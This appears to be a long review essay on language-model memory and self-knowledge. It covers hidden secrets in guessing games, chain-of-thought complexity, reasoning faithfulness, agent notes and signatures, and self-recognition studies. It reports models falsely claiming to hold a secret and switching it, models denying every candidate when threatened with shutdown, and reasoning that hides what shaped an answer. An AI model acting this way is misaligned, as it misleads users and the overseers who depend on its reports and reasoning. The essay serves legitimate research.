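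A host can be perfectly consistent without keeping a secret. For each guess, it can draw a random number from those that still fit, answer as if that were the secret, and then forget it. In the tiny game, this host answers the guess of 23 with +2 or −1 with equal probability, just like a host that picked its number at random beforehand. The same holds for the full game, where the simulated player needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host. At the end, some number always fits every answer, but the last few answers determined which one. The user can't tell from a single game that the host had no secret, and this lets the host cheat. A host that always gave the answer leaving the most candidates made games last 8.37 guesses on average, 41% longer, without ever contradicting itself.

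Their remedy, Commit-Score-Reveal, moves the secret out of the model. Before the first guess, a server draws the number $s$ and a long random string $\rho$, and publishes a fingerprint of the two, $\text{SHA256}(\rho \,\|\, s)$. Without the random string, a user could fingerprint all 27,216 possible numbers and look up the answer. Ordinary code scores the guesses and the model only passes on the results, so it has no secret to remember. At the end, the server reveals $s$ and $\rho$, and the user recomputes the fingerprint to check that the number never changed. This check works because in practice nobody can find a different pair with the same fingerprint.

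On 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five number-guessing games against ChatGPT Voice. ChatGPT said at the start of each game that it had picked a number, but it contradicted itself in all five, first on turns 4, 5, 5, 7 and 6 respectively. In the fourth game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The player guessed 73685, and ChatGPT answered +2, which contradicted those answers. When the player gave up and asked for the number, ChatGPT gave one in four of the games and said in the other that it had forgotten. The numbers it gave contradicted most of its earlier answers, including all eight in the first game.

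A host might have a secret number and still contradict itself by scoring guesses badly. Huang and colleagues found something like this in a game about the size, weight and hardness of objects. They told GPT-4o at every step which object it had chosen and supplied the correct rankings, but it still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games of up to 250 questions. However, occasional mistakes don't explain well why a number would conflict with all eight answers. Five games from one account are a small sample, but they suggest that the host made up the number at the end.

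### Is "I have picked a number" a false report?

When a model says it has picked a number, Kocakir and Ugurdag call this a false statement about the system's own state, even if unintentional. Taken literally, they are right whenever that state leaves many numbers open. If the weights and the prompt put nearly all the probability on 17, the claim is closer to the truth, because the number is nearly settled even though nothing resembling a decision took place. Models can also plan a word before writing it, as with the rhyme "fight", so a tester can't dismiss every such claim in advance.

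Baldelli and colleagues found an odd case in November 2025, when they tried Hangman on three commercial chatbots. A summary of Gemini 3's hidden reasoning showed it choosing GALAXY, and it then told the user that it had a word in mind, which was true at the time. On the next turn, the summary gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini told the user there was no A, falsely implying that the word had not changed.

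A model that falsely claims to have thought of something isn't necessarily lying. Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's falsehoods to those of a person who makes things up without meaning harm. The chatbot is playing the host of a game, and a host would say they had thought of something. Shkolnikov reserves the word "deceit" for output that misrepresents information the system has, with intent to mislead. To call the claim deceit by that standard, someone would have to show that the model represented the absence of a number while claiming to have one. When asked, the commercial chatbots admitted that they had no stored word, and GPT-5.1 described its earlier claim as "role-play, not an actual stored state". These answers are weak evidence of what the chatbots represented when the game began, because the question had told them to admit it if they couldn't see the word in the conversation.

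Evidence of deception is stronger when the model has recorded its secret. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models write down their chosen object in every reply, then forked the game and asked about each candidate object in a separate branch. Without a threat, no model denied every candidate. When the instructions said that losing meant immediate shutdown, Qwen3 235B denied every candidate in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did. GPT-OSS 20B also denied every candidate in many of its plain games, but those denials didn't contradict a recorded choice because it had none.

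## Written reasoning and stored notes as memory

In the Hangman experiments, models kept their secrets far better when they could write privately and reread the text on later turns. Writing also lets a model solve problems it otherwise can't. A network has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it and use every layer again.

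Suppose a lamp is off and a user gives a model seven instructions: flip, leave, flip, flip, leave, flip, flip. With a chain of thought, the model can write the state of the lamp after each one: on, on, off, on, on, off, on. The latest word records everything the model needs from the earlier instructions, so in each pass it only has to apply one instruction to that word, which is easy however long the list is.

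If the model writes nothing down, it has to process all seven instructions in one pass. It could count the flips and check whether the total is odd. It could also combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, since two flips cancel out, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Pairing takes three rounds for seven instructions and ten for a thousand, and each round uses some of the model's layers.

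In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same problem in the form of a string of digits and asked whether a particular digit occurred an even or odd number of times. The models scored close to chance when they had to answer immediately.

### What a fixed number of layers can do

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the resources they need grow with the length of the input. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what complexity theory has established about transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. The most relevant class here is TC0, which contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at every input length, using AND, OR and NOT gates and gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1. The circuits may get wider, within limits, as the input grows. A transformer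 that answers at once is similar, because it has the same number of layers however long the question is.

For an input of $n$ symbols, the main results are:

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About $n$ | All regular languages, but nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time |
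| Any power of $n$ | Exactly the class P |

A regular language is a yes-or-no problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. The lamp problem needs two states, on and off. P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the results for linear and polynomial chains by having a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape:

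$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$$

If a Turing machine can solve a problem in about $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can solve it by writing about $t(n)$ tokens. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved, so the text can replace the machine's tape. The transformer adds up the recorded moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, then looks up the symbol the machine last wrote there.

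Very short chains add little. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a logarithmic chain can't solve problems outside L, a class that may be somewhat larger than TC0, and they knew of no concrete problem that such a chain would help solve. The survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta includes a tighter bound, which places these transformers within TC0.

These theorems don't explain the poor scores on the digit problem. Checking whether a count is even is in TC0, so the theorems don't rule out a transformer that does it in one pass. The models Xu and colleagues tested had not learned to. A better example of the proved limit is tracking a ball under one of five cups while somebody swaps two cups at a time. Doing this for any number of swaps is a problem outside TC0, unless TC0 equals a class called NC1, which most complexity theorists doubt. With a chain of thought, the model only has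 to write the number of the right cup after each swap. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, as of August 2026 nobody had proved that TC0 differs even from P, so the separation from NC1 was also unproved.

The limit also concerns inputs of unbounded length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated that 32 layers are enough to recognise any regular language in strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers in strings of up to about 440,000. Those figures imply roughly four more layers each time the length doubles. With the right weights, a large model could therefore follow the cups through a very long list of swaps without writing anything. The theorems show that such weights exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but not that training would find them.

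Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured how much written reasoning helps, using three models from 2024. On school mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 7B got 23.1% right when it had room only for the answer and 91.1% when it could write out its working. Across two mathematics benchmarks and all three models, the gain was between 54 and 68 percentage points. On two benchmarks of mostly factual questions, the gain was at most 4.6 points, although the models may have seen some of those questions in training. On programming tasks, however, written reasoning lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 74.4% to 45.7%.

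The pattern fits the idea that writing helps when a problem has many steps that depend on earlier ones, but a formal limit can't be the direct cause. Kurtulush used a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu that, unlike the TC0 results, doesn't rely on unproved conjectures. Kurtulush calculated that the theorem guarantees failure in these models only for prompts longer than about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens.

### How much the model foresees

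A model that can plan a rhyme before writing the line might also work out an answer before writing the reasoning. The chain of thought would then be a report of a calculation the model had already finished. Xu and colleagues tested this by training small networks called probes to read the final answer from the model's internal vectors at each point in its reasoning. They used Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that they had trained on the test problems to give it the best chance of planning ahead.

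On the digit problem, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of only 51% for both models when one digit remained to count. Immediately after the last digit, the probability was 97% for the specially trained model and 94% for Qwen3-32B. A probe can miss information in a form it can't read, so the 51% alone doesn't prove that the answer was absent. But the models also did no better than chance when they had to answer without writing out the count, which suggests that the written count produced the answer.

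For questions about common knowledge, the probe could often read an answer within the first few tokens. This early answer was less accurate than the one the model gave when told to skip its reasoning, so Xu and colleagues describe it as a rough impression rather than a plan. It was still informative. When they let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning wherever confidence in the early answer was high, the model did so on 16.2% of common-sense questions and none of the digit problems, and its average accuracy over all twelve tasks fell by 0.03 points.

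The models also represented only a short stretch of the text ahead. The probe for the specially trained model had the correct token among its top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, but did worse further ahead. It could rarely predict how long the reasoning would be, except on problems where that length follows from the length of the question.

### What written reasoning leaves out

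Even when the model needs its chain of thought, the text may not record everything that led to the answer, because attention can still draw on the prompt directly while the model writes the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if the prompt $P$ affects the answer $A$ through the written chain of thought $C$ ($P \rightarrow C \rightarrow A$), and treats a direct influence of $P$ on $A$ as a shortcut.

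Researchers usually look for shortcuts missing from a model's written reasoning by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the model switches to the hinted answer but its reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 Anthropic study of models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found that the reasoning was faithful in as few as 25% of cases for some types of hint.

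Such percentages depend heavily on the scoring. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a judge based on Claude Sonnet rated 69.7% of cases faithful, while a second automatic method rated 82.6% faithful. The two methods differed most on hints that appeal to the user's opinion, by 43 points. The study also found that models often acknowledged a hint in their hidden reasoning but left it out of the answer shown to the user.

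These omissions limit what a model can later learn about itself from rereading its reasoning. If a user asks why it chose an answer, the model can repeat its written reasons and leave out the hint again. The hint is still in the context, so the model might infer that it had an effect, but so could any other reader of the conversation. Written reasoning can also mislead through what it includes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* mentions experiments, known as "Reasoning Theater", in which models settled on an answer early and kept writing as though they were still working it out.

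A complete transcript can also contain reasoning that the model can no longer use, because some systems save memory by discarding parts of the KV cache while the text stays in the transcript. In *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?*, Ai, He and Guo (2026) gave models the same finished reasoning under various kinds of cache compression. When the compression discarded tokens, the models often still gave the right answer, but their derivation no longer supported it. Storing every token at lower precision did much less damage.

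In a further test on competition mathematics, Ai and colleagues had models generate their reasoning with a full or compressed cache, then planted a wrong answer in it. The model kept its original answer in 91.1% of cases with a full cache, but in 35.6% with AdaKV, a compression method that discards tokens. Some of that drop may just reflect less stable answers, since AdaKV also reduced the share of problems solved from 56.7% to 23.3%.

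### Reasoning in vectors

A written token carries little information from one pass to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 5,000 16-bit numbers can hold 80,000. Latent reasoning passes on vectors instead of tokens. In Coconut, a 2024 method described by Kshirsagar (2026) in *The Weight of Silence*, the network's final vector at one position becomes the input at the next. The model repeats this for a number of steps and then returns to writing words. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, calls these vectors continuous thoughts and notes that they have no inherent meaning as text.

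Coconut lets a vector from the last layers reach the first layers of the next pass without being turned into a written token. In principle, this vector could represent several possible next steps, whereas a token specifies only one. These steps involve no random sampling, so the vectors depend only on the preceding context and the weights, and rerunning the model in the same way recreates them.

The visible transcript no longer contains the intermediate results. If the service keeps the cache entries for the vectors, the model is in a different state after generating a reply than after the same reply is pasted in without those entries. Keeping the model's written reasoning has the same kind of effect.

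A model that has latent thoughts doesn't necessarily use them as memory. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves with latent reasoning, then replaced the latent thought vectors with random noise of the same size. The share of legal moves didn't change. Replacing all the thoughts with a single fixed vector worked equally well, and removing them reduced performance only slightly. Performance collapsed only when the vectors were set to zero. Kshirsagar concludes that the training had improved the weights and that the model wasn't using its thoughts as a scratchpad. The experiment tested one model on one game, so other models with latent reasoning may behave differently.

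### From one turn to the next

The service decides whether the conversation it sends back to the model on each turn includes the model's hidden reasoning. As *what is reasoning* explains, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models write their reasoning and answer as one stream of text with special markers between them, and a program sends the two parts to different places. To keep the reasoning for the next turn, the service only has to put it back into the conversation.

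According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, the interface does this by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. All models need their reasoning back after pausing mid-reply to use a tool, such as a search engine, because they are still writing the same reply.

In *Reasoning models*, a guide from when GPT-5.5 was current, OpenAI likewise tells developers to pass reasoning back during tool use. According to newer documentation, OpenAI returns the reasoning in encrypted form by default, and only some models support the setting that retains reasoning from all earlier turns. It is not known whether some consumer products keep their reasoning. For example, Kocakir and Ugurdag found no documentation on whether ChatGPT Voice does.

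Whether a model retains its hidden reasoning affects what it can accurately report later. Suppose it considers opening a poem with a storm, rejects the idea in its hidden reasoning, and writes about elephants. If the user then asks what other openings it considered, a model with access to that reasoning can look up the answer, while one without access can only suggest plausible openings.

The text a user sees can differ from the text the model can reread. Anthropic never shows customers the raw reasoning. If a developer asks to see it, a different model writes a summary, which the original model doesn't receive. If a user then pastes this summary into the chat and asks "Did you write this?", the original model is seeing it for the first time. The summary describes that model's reasoning, but another model wrote it.

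### Notes that outlast a conversation

A new conversation normally begins without any text from earlier ones. To give the model something like long-term memory, a program has to store text and include it in a later context. The simplest way is to store the conversation itself. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes a service that saves messages, tool calls and their results so that developers can continue a conversation in another session or on another device.

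Long conversations eventually outgrow the context window. Anthropic offers compaction, which replaces older turns with a summary and can keep the most recent turns word for word. The model then depends on the summary for what happened in the older turns. If the summary records a decision but not the reasons for it, the model can only guess why it was made.

Other systems save selected facts. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, ChatGPT's memory stores facts about the user and insights from past chats, and the user can inspect it. They left it on during their number-guessing games, but it didn't prevent the contradictions. The feature is meant to personalise conversations, so it's unlikely to save a secret number that the model never wrote.

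An agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, can also keep notes in a file and read them in a later session. If there are too many notes to include in the model's input at once, a retrieval system searches them and adds the passages that seem most relevant. The model can then miss one of its own stored notes because the search failed to find it.

With all these methods, the model remembers by reading. The internal states from the earlier session are lost unless the program also saved the cache. Role labels may not show that the model wrote the notes. In Anthropic's interface, tool results arrive as user messages, so an agent that opens its own notes receives them under the user's label.

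### True notes and forged ones

Suppose an agent's file contains the line "The client approved the higher budget on Tuesday." The agent may have written it after reading an email, or someone else with access to the file may have added it. If the rest of the context is the same, the model can't do better than chance at telling the two cases apart, just as it can't distinguish its own poem from an identical pasted one.

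A forger who doesn't know the model's exact wording may write in a detectably different style, but a short note provides little evidence of this. If each token is only 5% more likely to come from the model than from the forger, a 12-token note moves even odds to $1.05^{12} \approx 1.8$ to 1, so the model should be about 64% confident that it wrote the note. Even that may be too high, because most people would write a line about a budget in much the same way. The content can provide better evidence, for instance if the email is still available and mentions no approval. But checking the email only tests whether the note is true, and a forged note can be true.

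More reliable evidence has to come from outside the wording, such as a record of who changed the file or a cryptographic check. Anthropic uses such a check for hidden reasoning. Each block of reasoning comes with a signature, an encrypted copy of the full text, which the developer's program sends back on the next turn. The interface uses the signature to verify that Claude generated the block. The server also reconstructs the original reasoning from the signature, so the model still receives it if the program changes the visible summary.

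A genuine block could still be placed in an altered conversation. Anthropic found that users could get Claude to print its hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a block, and could then use that reasoning to train other models. On its newest models, the interface therefore also checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages match those that produced the block. This check applies to every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created since 31 August 2026 for several others. If any of these inputs have changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed.

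This protects reasoning much better than it protects ordinary replies. Outside tool use, a developer may omit the reasoning from earlier turns, which leaves no block for the interface to check. An altered reply can then reach the model as plain text under the assistant's label.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the model reading the reasoning wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 can read reasoning by Claude Opus 5.5, so when a conversation switches from Opus to Fable, Fable receives verified reasoning that Opus wrote. If Fable assumed it had written all the reasoning in that position, it would be wrong, even though the check had worked as intended. The server's software checks the signature before the model runs, so the model's reason for trusting the text is what it knows about the system, not a memory of writing it.

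## Telling its own text from that of others

When a user pastes a poem into a new conversation and asks who wrote it, the model has only the poem to go by. There is a statistical limit to how well even a perfect reader could answer.

### The best possible score

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives this limit for telling human writing from AI writing, and the same calculation works for any two authors. Suppose that the model and another author are equally likely to have written the text. An ideal judge knows $p_M(x)$ and $p_O(x)$, the probabilities of every possible text under the two authors, and always names the author with the higher one. The judge is wrong whenever the text came from the author with the lower one, which happens at a rate of

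$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \min\{p_M(x),\,p_O(x)\} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\text{TV}\right)$$

TV is the total variation distance between the authors. It is 0 if they write every text with the same probability and 1 if no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.2, the best possible judge is 60% accurate.

A longer text usually allows a better score because each token can add evidence. The natural measure of that evidence is the log-likelihood ratio,

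$$s(x)=\sum_t \log\frac{p_M(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_O(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. One nat in the model's favour multiplies the odds that the model wrote the text by about 2.7.

Suppose that the model's tokens favour the model by 0.05 nats on average, and that the other author's tokens favour the other author by the same amount. This is a small difference, roughly that of each token being 5% more likely under its real author. If the tokens contribute independently, the total for $n$ tokens follows something close to a bell curve, with a mean of $0.05n$ and a variance of twice that. The best possible accuracy is then

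$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{0.05\,n/2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sentence of 20 tokens contains 1 nat of evidence on average, and the ideal judge gets 76% of such sentences right. A text of 400 tokens contains 20 nats, and the judge gets 99.9% right.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, proved a general version of this. When a judge has to decide which of two authors wrote a set of independent samples, the lowest possible error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, as long as the two authors differ at all. The number of samples needed grows with $1/\text{TV}^2$, where TV is the total variation distance between the two authors' text distributions, so if that distance is halved, the judge needs roughly four times as many samples.

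Tokens in real text aren't independent, though. Schnell points out that extra text can never make the ideal judge worse, but it may not help. If two assistants differed only in how they greet the user, nothing after the greeting would be evidence of which one wrote the text.

A language model also falls short of the ideal judge. It may have a good estimate of what it would write itself, at least if the tester includes the original prompt, but it has to guess how other authors write. (G. and Lindsey found that models of about 70 billion parameters have lower entropy when reading their own text than when reading other models' text, by 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token. That isn't a likelihood ratio, so it can't replace the 0.05 in the formula.)

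Real texts contain evidence of their source that outside programs can use. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a program to learn how each family of language models writes and to compare how likely a text would be from each. When both the subject area and the model versions were new to it, the program named the right source 74.27% of the time, nine percentage points more than the best competing method.

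### Summaries and security questions

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human summaries. Each model then saw one of its own summaries next to one by a person or another model, and had to pick its own. GPT-4 scored 73.5% without any training for the task, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and Llama 2 could not tell its own from those of other models.

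The models' answers often depended on the order of the summaries. When the researchers swapped them, GPT-4 reversed its answer in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%, averaged over questions about authorship and quality. The researchers therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

They also showed each model a single summary and asked whether the model had written it. Only GPT-4 had any real ability to tell its own summaries from others. It still answered "no" to nearly all of them, including its own, but it gave "yes" a slightly higher probability when the summary was its own. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to answer "yes" regardless of who had written the summary.

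Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, using a test based on the security questions that companies use to identify customers. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, wrote questions whose answers were supposed to reveal which model had given them. All ten then answered the questions without being told their purpose. Each model then had to pick its own answer from two, three or five options, and did this more than 45,000 times. Some models scored above chance and others well below it.

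A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50% on pairs, so a model that scores much lower must be favouring other answers over its own. Davidson and colleagues concluded that the models were picking the answer they thought was best. Weak models preferred strong models' answers to their own, strong models preferred their own, and the ranking resembled public leaderboards, with GPT-4 as the exception. The overall pattern stayed the same when the researchers asked models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written. A strong model could therefore score well on this test by choosing the answer it preferred, without recognising it as its own.

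On a few questions, certain models picked out their own answer more than 90% of the time, often because it contained a stock opening, a refusal or unusual formatting. Llama 3 70B, for example, tended to compliment the user. But models did no better on questions they had written, so they didn't seem able to predict which questions would make their answers recognisable.

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published the same year, used a different task. A model continues the opening of a human text and later has to tell its continuation from the original. Lindsey describes the results as mixed, with some models scoring clearly above chance.

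### A chat model, its base model and a "self" vector

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, used both summaries and continuations, and concentrated on one small open model, the chat version of Llama 3 8B. At first, the model could tell its own text from human text in all four collections, and from other models' text in most of them. But its texts were often longer than the alternatives, and it was using length as a cue. After they trimmed the texts to equal length, the model could still tell its own writing from human writing, but mostly not from other models' writing.

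They also showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. They counted a success when "yes" was more probable after the model's own text than after the human one, so a general bias towards yes or no didn't affect the score, and guessing at random would succeed 50% of the time.

| Texts | Chat model | Base model | Own text less surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% | 80% |
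| XSum summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% | 54% |
| Dolly (tasks based on Wikipedia) | 52.3% | 49.5% | 64% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% | 99% |

The chat model's result on Dolly could easily be chance, but its other three results are unlikely to be. The last column, from the two-text version of the test, gives the share of pairs in which the chat model's own text had lower perplexity than the human one. Always choosing the text with lower perplexity would have beaten the chat model's scores on three of the four collections. But the model's choices had little or no correlation with perplexity, so it was apparently relying on something else.

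Ackerman and Panickssery think the chat model learned its own style during post-training, from exposure to its own outputs. The length cue fits this explanation, since the chat model correctly treated long answers as typical of itself, while the base model took the longer text to be someone else's. But on trimmed texts the chat model could hardly tell itself from other assistants, which suggests it may have learned only what assistants in general sound like.

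The researchers then looked for the ability inside the network. They took 290 pairs of texts for which the chat model had identified both authors correctly, and calculated the average difference between its internal vectors for its own texts and for the human ones. They removed the parts of this difference that reflected the wording of the answer, such as "A" or "B". Adding the resulting vector to the residual stream at layers 14 to 16 made the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. With the vector added, the model claimed a news report about American election lawsuits that it otherwise attributed to a journalist.

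This shows that the vector can control the model's answer. To find out whether the model normally uses it, the researchers deleted it at layer 16. The probability that the model would claim a text as its own fell from about 50% to under 30%, regardless of who had written it. The vector had no such effect on unrelated questions, so it doesn't simply represent agreement.

In another experiment, the researchers added the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the answer position. The model became more likely to claim that text as its own, and when it had to choose between two texts, they could make it switch its choice. Removing the vector from the text had a much weaker effect. The probability of the correct answer dropped in 53% to 58% of trials, where 50% would mean no effect. So the vector is only a small part of how the model judges style. The texts that activated it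 most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the other extreme were unpleasant or technical. This is roughly the difference between what post-training encourages and discourages.

### Tests on newer models

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, and every model judged all of them. When the models picked the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10.3% of the time on one set and 10.9% on the other, against 10% for random guessing. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves. GPT and Claude models wrote 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses for the short texts and 97.7% for the long ones.

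The written reasoning of four of the models helps explain this. These models treated a few famous model families as the top tier and associated good writing with them. GPT-5 wrote that the phrasing "not merely X but Y" was typical of Claude, but the text was by Gemini, which used "not merely" more than any other model. GPT-5 also sometimes dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake name, and a model that can't identify its own name can't pick itself from a list, even if it can recognise its own style.

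Bai and colleagues also asked each model, yes or no, whether it had written the text. Accuracy averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, below the 90% that always answering "no" would have scored. GPT-5, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek answered "no" for nearly every text. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. GLM-4.5 made the opposite mistake and claimed almost half of the texts as its own.

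Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, had one model write a story and another model, or sometimes the same one, rewrite part of it. The first model then had to find the rewritten part. Across six models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied a lot between pairs of models. Longer stories made the task harder. More text provides more evidence of who wrote it, but a longer story also has more places where the edit could be. Edits near the beginning or end were the hardest to find.

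An edited passage can stand out because it clashes with the text around it, and an attentive reader might notice that without knowing who wrote either part. It would be stronger evidence of self-recognition if a model found edits in its own stories more easily than other models did.

The self-recognition task in *AwarenessBench*, which Li and colleagues adapted from the Situational Awareness Dataset, has two versions. In both, a model continues the first 128 characters of a human text, then sees its own continuation and the human one labelled Entity 1 and Entity 2. In one version, it has to say which entity it is. In the other, it has to match two new texts to the entities, which it could do just by comparing styles. Chance is 50% in both versions. All 18 models beat chance on most of the benchmark's tasks. But the benchmark combines the two versions into one self-recognition score, so a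 score above 50% doesn't prove that a model knows which style is its own.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the answers. A model may distinguish its own texts from others and still say "yes" too often or too rarely. Suppose a model claims 50% of its own texts and 22% of everyone else's. Its balanced accuracy is 64%, so it has some ability. But in the test by Bai and colleagues, where the model wrote only one text in ten, its plain accuracy would be 75%, below the 90% it would get by always saying no.

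Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of its own texts that a model finds with the share of its claims that are correct. Every model scored below 30%, but the imaginary model would score 29%, so the yes-or-no results are compatible with a modest ability to recognise text. The models' failure to name authors from a list is stronger evidence against such an ability, although they may have failed partly because they didn't know the names.

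The rarity of a model's own texts also matters outside the laboratory. Schnell gives the example of a detector that is right about 95% of AI-written essays and 95% of human ones. If only one essay in a hundred is by AI, 84% of the essays it flags as AI-written are by humans. Similarly, few of the texts that people ask a chatbot about are its own, so GPT-5's tendency not to identify texts as its own may be quite sensible.

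Presenting two texts together makes the task easier for any judge. In the earlier example, the ideal judge identified the author of a single 20-token sentence 76% of the time. Given two such sentences, one by each author, it would match them to their authors 84% of the time, because both sentences provide evidence. Pairs also prevent a model from answering "no" every time, but they let it choose the better or longer text, whether or not it wrote that text.

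Results also depend heavily on who the other author is. Models have been best at telling their own text from human writing, but *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* shows why this success can be misleading. When the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B judged one-sentence news summaries, it gave the answer "Me" an average probability of about 0.85 for its own and 0.16 for human ones. But it gave "Me" a similarly high probability for summaries by its own base model and for other off-policy summaries. The paper suggests that the model recognises text it could have produced.

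The same model could also fail to recognise its own texts if their style differed from its usual one. The ordinary Assistant claimed the summaries it had written as a librarian with a probability of 0.89, but those it had written as a pirate with a probability of only 0.05. If the researcher gave the model a persona before asking about authorship, it usually claimed the texts it had written in that persona, with an average probability of 0.78. Sometimes it also claimed texts it had written in a different persona. As a pirate it claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

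The model denied writing passages from Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, even though it had memorised them and was very certain of each next word, so predictability alone doesn't explain its answers. Predictability was still related to them. Across 22 personas, the less certain the Assistant was of a text's next words compared with the persona that wrote it, the less likely it was to claim the text as its own ($r=-0.81$).

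### Signals that models don't report

A model's activations can contain evidence of authorship that its answers don't reflect. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (*Cognitive Surgery*, 2025) showed three models of about 8 billion parameters one text at a time and asked whether they had written it. Averaged over several other authors, Qwen scored 39.4%, Llama 48.7% and a DeepSeek model 48.8%, where chance is 50%. Yet texts by different authors produced clearly separate clusters of vectors inside the models. Zhou and colleagues call this implicit awareness and suggest that the information is lost when the model turns its final vector into word probabilities.

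They then built a program to make the models answer correctly. It compares the final vector for a text with typical vectors for the model's own texts and for other texts, classifies the text as one or the other, and edits the vector so that the model gives that answer. Average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for DeepSeek. But these figures measure how well the program identifies authors, because the edit pushes the model to give the program's answer. The same method might work on letters by two strangers, and that wouldn't show that the model had been implicitly aware of who they were. The loss of information in the final step doesn't explain much by itself either, because models answer many other questions correctly through the same step.

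Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, found an even clearer signal. They had models summarise 8,192 BBC articles in one or two sentences. They then trained a linear classifier on the average activations at one layer to tell these summaries from the BBC's own, and compared it with perplexity. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary by the model ranks above a randomly chosen human one, so 50% is chance.

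| Model | Activations, with prompt | Perplexity, with prompt | Activations, summary only | Perplexity, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 100% | 99.7% | 99.99% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.99% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.96% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

When the model could see the original prompt, perplexity alone distinguished its own text from that of others almost perfectly. Without the prompt, it was about as good as guessing for the Llama models, and Ministral usually assigned lower perplexity to the human summaries than to its own, perhaps because the human ones were in its training data. A text may be exactly what a model would write in reply to a request but very surprising without that request. Low perplexity is therefore a poor guide to whether a model wrote a pasted poem if the user doesn't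 include the request that led to it.

The classifier worked with or without the prompt, and when Ardoin and colleagues trained it on one area of news, it worked well on others. But the only other authors in this test were human, so the classifier may have learned to tell AI summaries from human ones. A network also represents many properties of any text it reads, and a classifier may detect properties that the network can't use to answer a question.

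In experiments by Ackerman and Panickssery, a base model's own texts activated the "self" vector more strongly than human texts did, as they did in the chat model. But the base model's answers were no better than chance and had no relation to the strength of the activation. In the chat model, activation strength did correlate with the answers, but only at 0.11 to 0.15. Post-training seems to have weakly connected the signal to the model's answers.

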